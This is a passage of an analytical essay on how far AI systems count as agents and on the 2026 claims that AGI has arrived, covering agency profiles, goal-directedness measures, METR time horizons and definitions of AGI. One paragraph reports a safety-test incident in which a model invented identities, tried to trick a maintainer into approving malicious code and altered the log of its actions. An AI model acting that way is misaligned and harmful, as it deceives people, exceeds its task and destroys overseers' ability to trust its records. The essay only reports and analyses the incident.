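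Unlike a plain yes or no, a minimum with degrees above it allows for the large differences between a bacterium and a person, even if both are agents. It can also make the exact boundary less important. In countries that tax income only above an allowance, someone who earns slightly more than the allowance pays very little tax, so being just above or just below it makes little difference. If barely being an agent meant having very little agency, a mistake about whether a thermostat is an agent would hardly matter.

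But neither theory works quite like the tax. If Dung counts the thermostat as having a goal, the thermostat has more efficacy than the chess program, and neither dominates the other. If he decides it has none, all its other values drop to zero and the chess program dominates it. Dung accepts that agency probably has borderline cases, but here one borderline judgement changes the thermostat's whole profile. Ferreira's minimum has a sharper cutoff, since a system with a trace of all five elements is an agent but one with four in full and none of the fifth is not.

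The words "at least in part" also bring back the vagueness. A thermostat senses the temperature, has a setting and responds to feedback, but it doesn't seem to judge what matters. When bacteria meet attractive and repellent chemicals together, they swim towards or away from them depending on the strength of each, and it is unclear whether this counts as judging what matters, even in part. A sorites series could run from such a bacterium to a person making the same kind of choice, with no obvious point at which judging begins.

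Treating agency as a matter of degree doesn't help us choose the minimum either. Barandiaran and colleagues would count the bacterium as an agent but not the self-taught chess program, while Butlin's stated conditions include the chess program and seem to exclude the bacterium. Measuring either system more precisely wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about whether a system's goals have to come from keeping itself going or from learning what its actions lead to.

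## How far present AI systems are agents

The accounts that differ on bacteria and chess programs also differ on LLMs. On Butlin's account, a model trained only to predict text resembles the picture-labelling program AlexNet, because its predictions don't affect the text it receives next in training. But developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing software, where each command affects what the model receives next and the reward depends on the outcome. These models seem to meet both of his conditions for agency.

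Current models would probably pass Kenton and colleagues' test too, at least within a single job. If a user explains that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, a model will normally stop using it to save files. The intentional stance also works, since an easy way to predict the model's next action is to ask what would get the program working. But Barandiaran and colleagues require norms that come from the system itself, and the model does not deteriorate if the program still crashes. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) cites later work in which Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions and conclude that current LLMs are not agents.

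### Four dimensions of agency in AI

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each AI system a profile instead of a verdict. The profile has four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without direction or control by whoever the system works for. At level 3 it does most tasks alone but needs input for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight at all.
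- Efficacy is how much the system can change its surroundings, adjusted for how much those surroundings matter to people.
- Goal complexity runs from a single goal that the system pursues directly (level 1), through goals that it breaks into parts (level 3), to goals that it generates for itself without limit (level 5).
- Generality runs from one task (level 1), through several quite different kinds of task (level 3), to everything that human minds can do (level 5).

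Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count a system as an agent only if it pursues a goal and can affect its surroundings. They don't require it to have mental states like a person's. They set an agent's level of efficacy by adding two scores. The first is 1, 2 or 3 for minor, intermediate or comprehensive impact. The second is 0 if the system acts only in a simulation, 1 if it affects the world through people, and 2 if it acts on physical things directly.

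They rated the Go program AlphaGo and the 2022 chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 themselves. The table's other two rows apply their levels to a thermostat and to a software agent of late 2026, an LLM whose harness lets it run commands, edit files and keep working until a job is done.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
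| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Software agent, late 2026 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 3 or 4 |

A thermostat does one task automatically and pursues one goal directly. Its efficacy is surprisingly high because it changes the temperature of a real room without anyone's help. AlphaGo chooses its own moves, though people start the games and deal with technical faults. Its only goal is to win, which takes a long sequence of moves, and it changes nothing outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5 can handle many kinds of requests, but a person has to start each task and check the answer, and it affects the world only through what readers do with its replies.

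The software agent is harder to place. Level 4 for autonomy means doing everything alone in certain circumstances, which now seem to include well-specified programming work. Level 3 fits open-ended work better. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to concentrate on. METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, performed substantially better than another recent Claude model, but specifically on tasks with checkable results.

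The agent's efficacy depends on what its user lets it access, and the efficacy categories don't fit it well. An agent can wipe a company's database without a human intermediary, yet it handles no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave an earlier model with tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 3 for efficacy. A current agent can balance and order many subgoals, which is level 4 for goal complexity, but people still give it its main goals. Level 4 for generality requires success in the majority of human cognitive domains, and whether the agent has reached it depends on how we divide up the domains and what we count as success.

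Even with the lower figures, the software agent scores at least as high as the other three systems on every dimension, so on this scheme it is more of an agent than any of them, however the dimensions are weighted. The other three can't be ranked this way among themselves, because the thermostat leads on efficacy, AlphaGo on autonomy, and ChatGPT-3.5 on goal complexity and generality.

It is hard to accept that a thermostat has as much efficacy as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their efficacy levels a rough guide and say that the weighting of simulated and physical settings may need to change. They also stress that a profile describes a system in a particular setup. If a developer gives a chatbot a memory and access to a payment system, its agency on these dimensions goes up even though the model is the same.

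### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

Levels of this kind rest on judgement, and some researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness instead. The formula in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, compares a system's choices with those of an imaginary goal-seeker. The goal-seeker favours actions that serve a particular goal, more or less strongly, and is otherwise as random as possible. Researchers find the strength at which it best predicts the real system, then calculate:

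goal-directedness = average total, over all decisions, of [log₂ *p* − log₂(1/*n*)]

Here *p* is the probability that the goal-seeker would take the action the system took, and *n* is the number of actions available. Suppose a mouse can choose between four doors, one of which has cheese behind it. It picks that door 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The best-fitting goal-seeker chooses each door with the same probability as the mouse, and the mouse scores about 1.15 bits per choice. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 2 bits, and one that chose at random would score 0. The score reflects how unlikely it is that the system serves the goal by accident.

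A mouse that always went to the one door with a trap behind it would also score 2 bits for the goal of avoiding the trap, because the formula allows for goal-seekers that do worse than chance. This makes some sense, because a mouse that always finds the trap must be responding to it. The maximum score also depends on the number of options, which is a bigger limitation. A thermostat that always switches correctly between two settings scores 1 bit per decision, the most it can get. A chess program with 30 legal moves can score almost 5, partly because the game gives it more options.

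Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like this one confuse motivation with ability. A weak chess player may be trying as hard as a strong one. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

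A study in the spring of 2025 tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of around 10%, so a careful builder would measure several times and take an average. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring skill would let it average 17.4 cm, but its towers average 16.8 cm, it gains 1.8 cm over random picking out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

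Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the parts of the task separately, then used simulations to predict how well it would do on the whole task if it applied all the skills it had shown. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and extracts from Wikipedia interrupted them.

Most of the models fell short of 1. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and their shortfall was small enough to have been chance. Models that were more goal-directed on one task tended to be more goal-directed on the others, and prompts urging the models to try harder helped only a little.

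These results are evidence that a model's effort can differ from its ability, but combining skills may itself be a skill. If so, the models were less able than the simulations assumed, not less motivated. The results are also old. Everitt and colleagues left out the reasoning models of the time because those models kept inventing the environment's responses, and most software agents are now built on reasoning models.

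A thermostat always does everything it can to reach its setting, so it would score a perfect 1 for goal-directedness. Goal-directedness in this sense is one ingredient of agency, and a system can have it in full while being barely an agent. A high score isn't always desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

Both formulas require researchers to specify a goal or search for one that fits. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that this can't be done objectively, whether researchers watch a system's behaviour or look for goals in its internal states. The difficulty is greatest when two goals lead to the same behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with a harmful objective may act helpfully because that serves its objective for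 now. Some claims about goals can still be tested. A researcher who claims that a model's goal is to build a tall tower can change the blocks and see whether the model adjusts.

### The length of the tasks that models complete

The best-known measurement of AI agents is METR's "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in terms of how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of this form:

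chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time an expert takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If *h* is 40 hours and *k* is 1, the agent should succeed at 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks before publishing its latest estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A year earlier, the longest such tasks took a person about five hours.

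The models did much worse on tasks that depended on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, so a model with a horizon of a week can't necessarily work alone for a week. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and results on individual tasks vary. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of METR's tasks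 are self-contained and have a clear test of success. The people who set the human times had no previous experience of the project, so they were more like new contractors than established employees.

The exact figures are uncertain, especially for long tasks. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different assumptions about the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

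Equal multiples of time may not represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For the models, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond half an hour. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

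AI systems may perform far worse at work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at an 80% success rate with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The true gap may be smaller, because Naam had to infer the benchmark figures from a general index of capability, and some everyday requests are unclear or impossible to fulfil. But we would expect a gap in this direction if models are best at tasks with a clear test of success.

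METR's measure bears mainly on what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call goal complexity, which they suggest assessing by task length. It is much weaker evidence about autonomy, because someone at METR has already chosen the goal, written the instructions and defined success. A contractor who completes a week's work from a perfect specification has shown less independence than one who had to find out what the client needed.

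### Objections to calling language models agents

A common objection to calling LLMs agents is that they have no goals of their own, because developers and users supply them. But a goal's origin alone can't settle whether a system is an agent. Evolution and upbringing gave people many of their goals, and an accountant is an agent even while she works on accounts that her employer chose. The objection is stronger if it concerns what happens when the work is over, because the accountant still has projects she cares about, while a model does nothing without a prompt.

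Models also pursue subgoals that nobody gave them. Fourie describes a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release. During a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, invented several identities, and tried to trick one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered the record of its actions to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which a system adopts because they help it reach another goal. The main goal still came from the testers, so the case doesn't show that the model had a purpose of its own, but it does show that knowing who supplied the goal may tell us very little about what the system will do.

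Tim Crane objects that AI systems have no single point of view on the world. Thousands of copies of a model can run at once, telling one person that a novel is dull and another that it is a masterpiece, and the model never has to reconcile the two opinions. A person who said both would normally feel some pressure to decide between them.

This is a good reason not to treat a model as one agent across all its conversations. It is less convincing against a single run of a software agent, which has one set of notes, one plan and one job, and will usually correct the plan if a test contradicts the notes. Companies are a useful comparison. The philosopher Christian List, whose work Fourie summarises, thinks that an agent needs states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. He argues that well-organised firms and courts qualify, although no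 firm has a mental picture of the world. Manuel Velasquez objected that only a company's members really act, and that we just talk as if the company had intentions. Crane could make the same objection to software agents, but they have no members who could hold the intentions instead. If he means that an agent must have conscious experience, then the dispute is about consciousness, and a coherent plan won't settle it for him.

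Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, and two colleagues argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character. Their example was a game of twenty questions in which a person asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, and then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never had one object in mind and was producing the lines of someone who did. On this view, when a chatbot says that it wants to help or is afraid of being switched off, the wish or fear belongs to the character, as ambition belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor.

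The example is weaker for current models, because a model that reasons before it answers can write down an object at the start and keep to it if its harness preserves the reasoning. Everitt and colleagues' results also fit the view imperfectly. Telling models to be highly motivated made only a small difference, when it should have made a large one if they simply played whatever character a prompt described. The models may have lacked the skill to play that part, but their effort was also fairly consistent from task to task, which suggests a tendency of the model rather than the role.

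The more important reply, which Shanahan and his colleagues accept, is that role-play by a chatbot can have real effects. An actor who plays Macbeth kills nobody, but a chatbot that plays a swindler and has access to email can take someone's savings. The role-play account is therefore a reason to doubt what chatbots say about their feelings, but it doesn't show that nothing is pursuing a goal when a software agent spends hours on a job. The model, character and harness together choose actions for their results, whichever of the three we credit with the goal.

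### Whether intelligence brings agency with it

Many predictions about advanced AI assume that a sufficiently intelligent system will be an agent. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, rejects this assumption. He thinks the word "intelligence" covers two capacities. We call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. The two capacities normally go together in people, though a person with amnesia may have great expertise and learn nothing more. AI developers can separate them by training a model, testing it, and then releasing a version that no longer changes.

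Drexler also thinks intelligence is a resource for solving problems, not an entity. One model designs proteins, another proves theorems, and a third controls a vehicle. Engineers can copy them, combine them and have one delegate work to another. He argues that these models together amount to intelligence without forming a being with a will, and he sees no sign that they will merge into one. Even superintelligent AI could take this form. He accepts that people can build powerful agents, but thinks agents have surprisingly small advantages, because other ways of organising the same abilities work as well and are easier to control.

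Drexler is right that great ability doesn't guarantee agency, as protein-predicting programs show. But some kinds of ability may be hard to have without agency, and METR's definition of a task helps identify them. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. Its long tasks are more like repairing a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. A pool of models that each answer one question can't do such a task unless something keeps track of the goal and decides what to try next.

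The longer time horizons of 2026 therefore count against Drexler's prediction that agents would add little, but not against his claim that they are optional. Developers built agents because customers wanted whole jobs done. Drexler could answer that even a week's work is bounded. An agent that repairs a program, hands over the result and stops is still closer to a service than to a being with lasting ambitions, and people can check its work before they start the next job. But while it is running, it may adopt subgoals that its users would never have approved, as Mythos 5 did. More capable systems can find more routes to their goals, including bad ones. Dividing the work among several limited systems would reduce this risk only if the system coordinating them is limited too.

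### Moral and legal standing

How far AI systems are agents affects how people ought to treat them. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues describe consciousness and "robust agency" as two routes by which an AI system might come to matter morally for its own sake. Robust agency involves pursuing goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires and, on more demanding versions, also reflecting on them. Long, Sebo and colleagues don't claim that present systems qualify, but they see a realistic possibility that some will in the near future and think companies should start assessing their models for consciousness and robust agency.

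On the agency route, a thermostat's perfect goal-directedness gives it no moral status, and a long time horizon alone wouldn't either. Moral status by this route depends on whether a system has aims that it could in some sense endorse or give up, which the tests of block-building and software repair don't measure. The objections about supplied goals and role play matter more for moral status than for predicting behaviour. A system can do as much damage pursuing a supplied goal as any other, but if it is only playing a character who wants something, it is doubtful that frustrating that wish wrongs anyone.

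Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against using intelligence as a guide to moral standing. People are used to thinking that a chimpanzee matters more than a beetle, partly because it is more intelligent. But AI systems have such unfamiliar combinations of abilities that their intelligence may not indicate their moral standing. A system that proves theorems might have no interests, while a much less capable system could be owed some consideration if it had experiences.

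A moral agent is someone who can deserve praise or blame. A baby has moral standing but is not a moral agent. Fourie also separates moral agency from legal agency, the ability to create or change legal rights and duties by acting. He classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. An adult who signs a contract has individual, human, legal agency. A corporation has collective, non-human, legal agency, which hardly anyone disputes. The two combinations Fourie calls controversial are individual non-human moral agency and individual non-human legal agency, which are the ones an AI system would fall under.

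Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the standard for moral agency, which depends on intentions and inner motives. Legal agency can be decided separately, because the law already gives a status to things without minds. He thinks legal agency may become useful where an AI system pursues an instrumental goal and nobody can trace the resulting harm to a particular person's decision. He accepts that existing law may be enough where a developer or company can be held responsible.

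Penalties work on companies because companies have money and want to keep it, which makes extending legal agency in this way difficult. An AI system has no assets unless the law lets it own some, and a fine would deter it only if it cared about losing them. Until both conditions are met, declaring the system legally responsible could mostly benefit the company that would otherwise have paid.

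## Declaring AGI, and other lines drawn for practical purposes

A law that made AI systems answerable for harm would have to define which systems it covered, whether or not agency has a natural boundary. Contracts and safety rules based on a system's capabilities also need a line. The cut-off claim is that people can usefully choose such a line. In 2026 most of the attention went to the line around AGI, because several researchers and executives announced that AI had already crossed it.

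### The case that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the boldest academic version of this claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February. They answered yes and called the evidence clear. They start from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that this requires both breadth, meaning ability in areas as different as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either.

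Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever hypothesis accounts best for the evidence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. LLMs now give us evidence of the same kind, and more of it than we ask of any one person.
4. The main rival explanation, that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data, has had to retreat each time they succeeded at something new.
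5. So the best explanation is that LLMs have general intelligence too.

The evidence in step 3 comes in three tiers, each more demanding than the last:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
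- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues judged that LLMs had reached the first two tiers. They didn't require the third, which very few people reach. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November gives LLMs a good claim to the third tier as well, at least in mathematics.

Chen and colleagues claim that LLMs are a clear case of general intelligence, so their argument doesn't depend on a sharp boundary. In a passage that *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) reproduces, they write that human general intelligence "admits degrees and variation", and that children, average adults and Einstein all have it at different levels. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as adding that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They think we can still recognise clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence,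 and pocket calculators, which lack it.

That is a lot to claim for systems with such uneven abilities. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, which makes it unlike both a person and a calculator. The blog post *Turing cycles* argues that human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the Nature title may be yes in one sense and no in another. Step 3 is strong for the abilities that the three tiers cover, but it provides little evidence about the others.

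Chen and colleagues set some of those others aside. They don't require a body, for example, and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story finds this puzzling, because they define general intelligence by what people can do yet dismiss the demand for motor control as a bias towards people. They could answer that motor control isn't a cognitive task, but then their account would depend heavily on which tasks count as cognitive.

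### Gold, conjurors and black boxes

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, thinks the word "cognitive" makes the definition circular, because "cognitive" tasks are often just tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad, because a mere imitation of intelligence would meet it. A miner who defined gold as a yellow metal couldn't use that definition to show that he had found gold and not pyrite. For Feser, the essence of intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He thinks people can do mathematics and science because they have that ability, but that doing them isn't what makes someone intelligent.

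Listing the tasks would easily fix the circularity. The comparison with pyrite is more serious, since the definition does cover only results. But a miner can test whether the metal is gold, whereas Feser offers no test that a machine might pass, and thinks none is needed. He argues that a conjuror's methods can only simulate magic, however good the show, and that a computer's methods can likewise only simulate thought, because it responds to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. He therefore denies that there is any evidence to explain, and rejects the idea of an inference to the best explanation.

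A conjuror's trick depends on arrangements made before the show. Nobody had arranged the answer to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859, so the comparison doesn't explain how an LLM could help to solve it. Feser could reply, as Searle argued with the Chinese room, that solving it still took no grasp of meaning, and no performance could refute that argument.

In a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that the comparison in step 2 is unfair because only people are black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, he argues, whereas engineers designed LLMs and know that they work by predicting text. He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, so we don't need to suppose that they are intelligent. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

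By that standard, nothing we understood completely could be intelligent. If neuroscientists one day explained every human remark by the activity of neurons, people would be no less intelligent. Vannacci also makes the mechanism sound better known than it is. "Predicting text" describes the task that developers set during training, but not the methods a model learned for doing it, which researchers are still working out. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the Nature article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

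The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more careful version of the point in the comments on Daily Nous. A glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocer's shop, unless we know that a lot of people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, knowing that engineers built a system to produce human-like text is a good reason to demand more evidence from it than from a person. New problems are the obvious source of that evidence, since the system can't have copied the answers.

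Maudlin goes further and says that no output alone could convince him, because a lookup table like Block's could produce it too. He thinks LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being impossibly large. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he thought the model had reached AGI, but left readers to decide. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and made the chips that trained the model.

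According to the AGI Society, neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang had offered a definition earlier in the year, when he first said AI had achieved AGI. R&D World reports that he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. TechSpot covered the second announcement under the headline *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

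Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus as calling Huang's statement an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". A financial incentive wouldn't make the statement false, but it would be a good reason to ask for a test that someone else can apply.

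Marcus had a test to offer. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. They describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring an expert, and four as close to the limits of the most proficient people. In the order they list them, the tasks are:

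| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
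| The most proficient people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make Nobel-level scientific discoveries; turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check |

A system that did all of the first six tasks would still need two more to pass. An ordinary adult would manage about four, and hardly anyone could do eight. Passing would therefore be impressive evidence of general intelligence, but failing shows very little, because almost every human would fail too. Forrester similarly complains that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

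When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks (quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*). The lack of successes may reflect a lack of attempts as much as the limits of AI. Under the rules, judges should consider what is technically feasible with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, and should not count a task as failed merely because nobody has attempted it. Astra learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people usually needed, which is evidence about the video-game task, though those games are much smaller than most commercial ones.

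### One model and many tests

The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests researchers have proposed since 1950. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. Nobody had tried Astra on several of the other tests. Some need a body, such as the Coffee Test, where a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

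The comparison also raises the question of which system, or group of systems, is supposed to be AGI. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society counts this as evidence about OpenAI's work in general, but warns against crediting one system with what several can do. Marcus and Brundage also rule out using ten completely separate systems. Without such a rule, a company could assemble a perfect profile from ten specialized systems without having a general one.

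Other researchers draw the line in different places. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. In his view, once a model has mastered language, there is no limit to the kinds of thing people can ask it to do. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since long before the term was fashionable, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do after reading far less. Chen and colleagues reject that requirement, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year.

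They also differ on autonomy. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Chen and colleagues don't require autonomy, and compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought this argument was much too hasty, because general intelligence may well require forming new goals when circumstances change.

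| Standard | What it asks for | Verdict on the leading models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Open-ended ability through language | Yes, and on earlier models too |
| Huang, earlier in 2026 | An agent that makes a briefly successful billion-dollar app | Yes, in Huang's opinion |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and better than people at most valuable work | Not established |
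| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten human abilities | No, on the latest published score, GPT-5's 57% |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Not yet |
| Bach | Better learning than ours from less reading | No |

People on opposite sides of this table could agree on all of Astra's test results. More results would change some of the verdicts, such as the one on Marcus and Brundage's tasks. They wouldn't bring Agüera y Arcas and Bach closer to agreement, because one asks how many things a system can do and the other asks how it learned to do them.

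### Several lines in place of one

Musser notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a framework that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, records both facts. It rates a system's performance against people on five levels above "no AI", and separately records whether the system is narrow or general. These are some of its original examples:

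| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
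| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

ChatGPT could write short essays competently in 2023, but the framework rated it "emerging" because it hadn't reached that level on most tasks. These examples are now very old, and today's leading models would surely rate higher. How much higher depends on which tasks we list and how finely we divide them, so the framework still has the problem of combining abilities. Its advantage is that misjudging a borderline system moves it by only one level, whereas with a single threshold the same mistake would turn a no into a yes. Forrester's title also gives a graded verdict, accepting that AGI has arrived but calling it barely competent.

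More levels don't help people who mean different things by the word. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes examining the definitions before judging anyone's claim that AGI has arrived. The procedure rates each definition low, partial or high on five questions:

- Does it supply a test whose result competent people would agree on?
- Does it require breadth, with the range of tasks fixed in advance or with success under unfamiliar conditions?
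- Does it say whether the system must be autonomous?
- Does it say exactly what the system has to match, such as the median adult or an expert?
- Will it mean the same thing next year?

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements the procedure is meant to expose.

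Aguilera Briones tested the definitions on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance could support the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, human mental tests or learning efficiency could not, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The performance definitions also rated low on breadth, because the person making the claim can choose the tasks. One person selected the definitions, rated them and ran the trial, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so others need to check the ratings. The five questions used to rate the definitions are still good ones, and Huang's September announcement fails all of them because it doesn't define AGI.

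Aguilera Briones accepts that researchers can study how systems behave, and what risks they pose, without deciding whether to call them AGI. But the definition matters when qualifying as AGI has immediate consequences.

### The AGI clause

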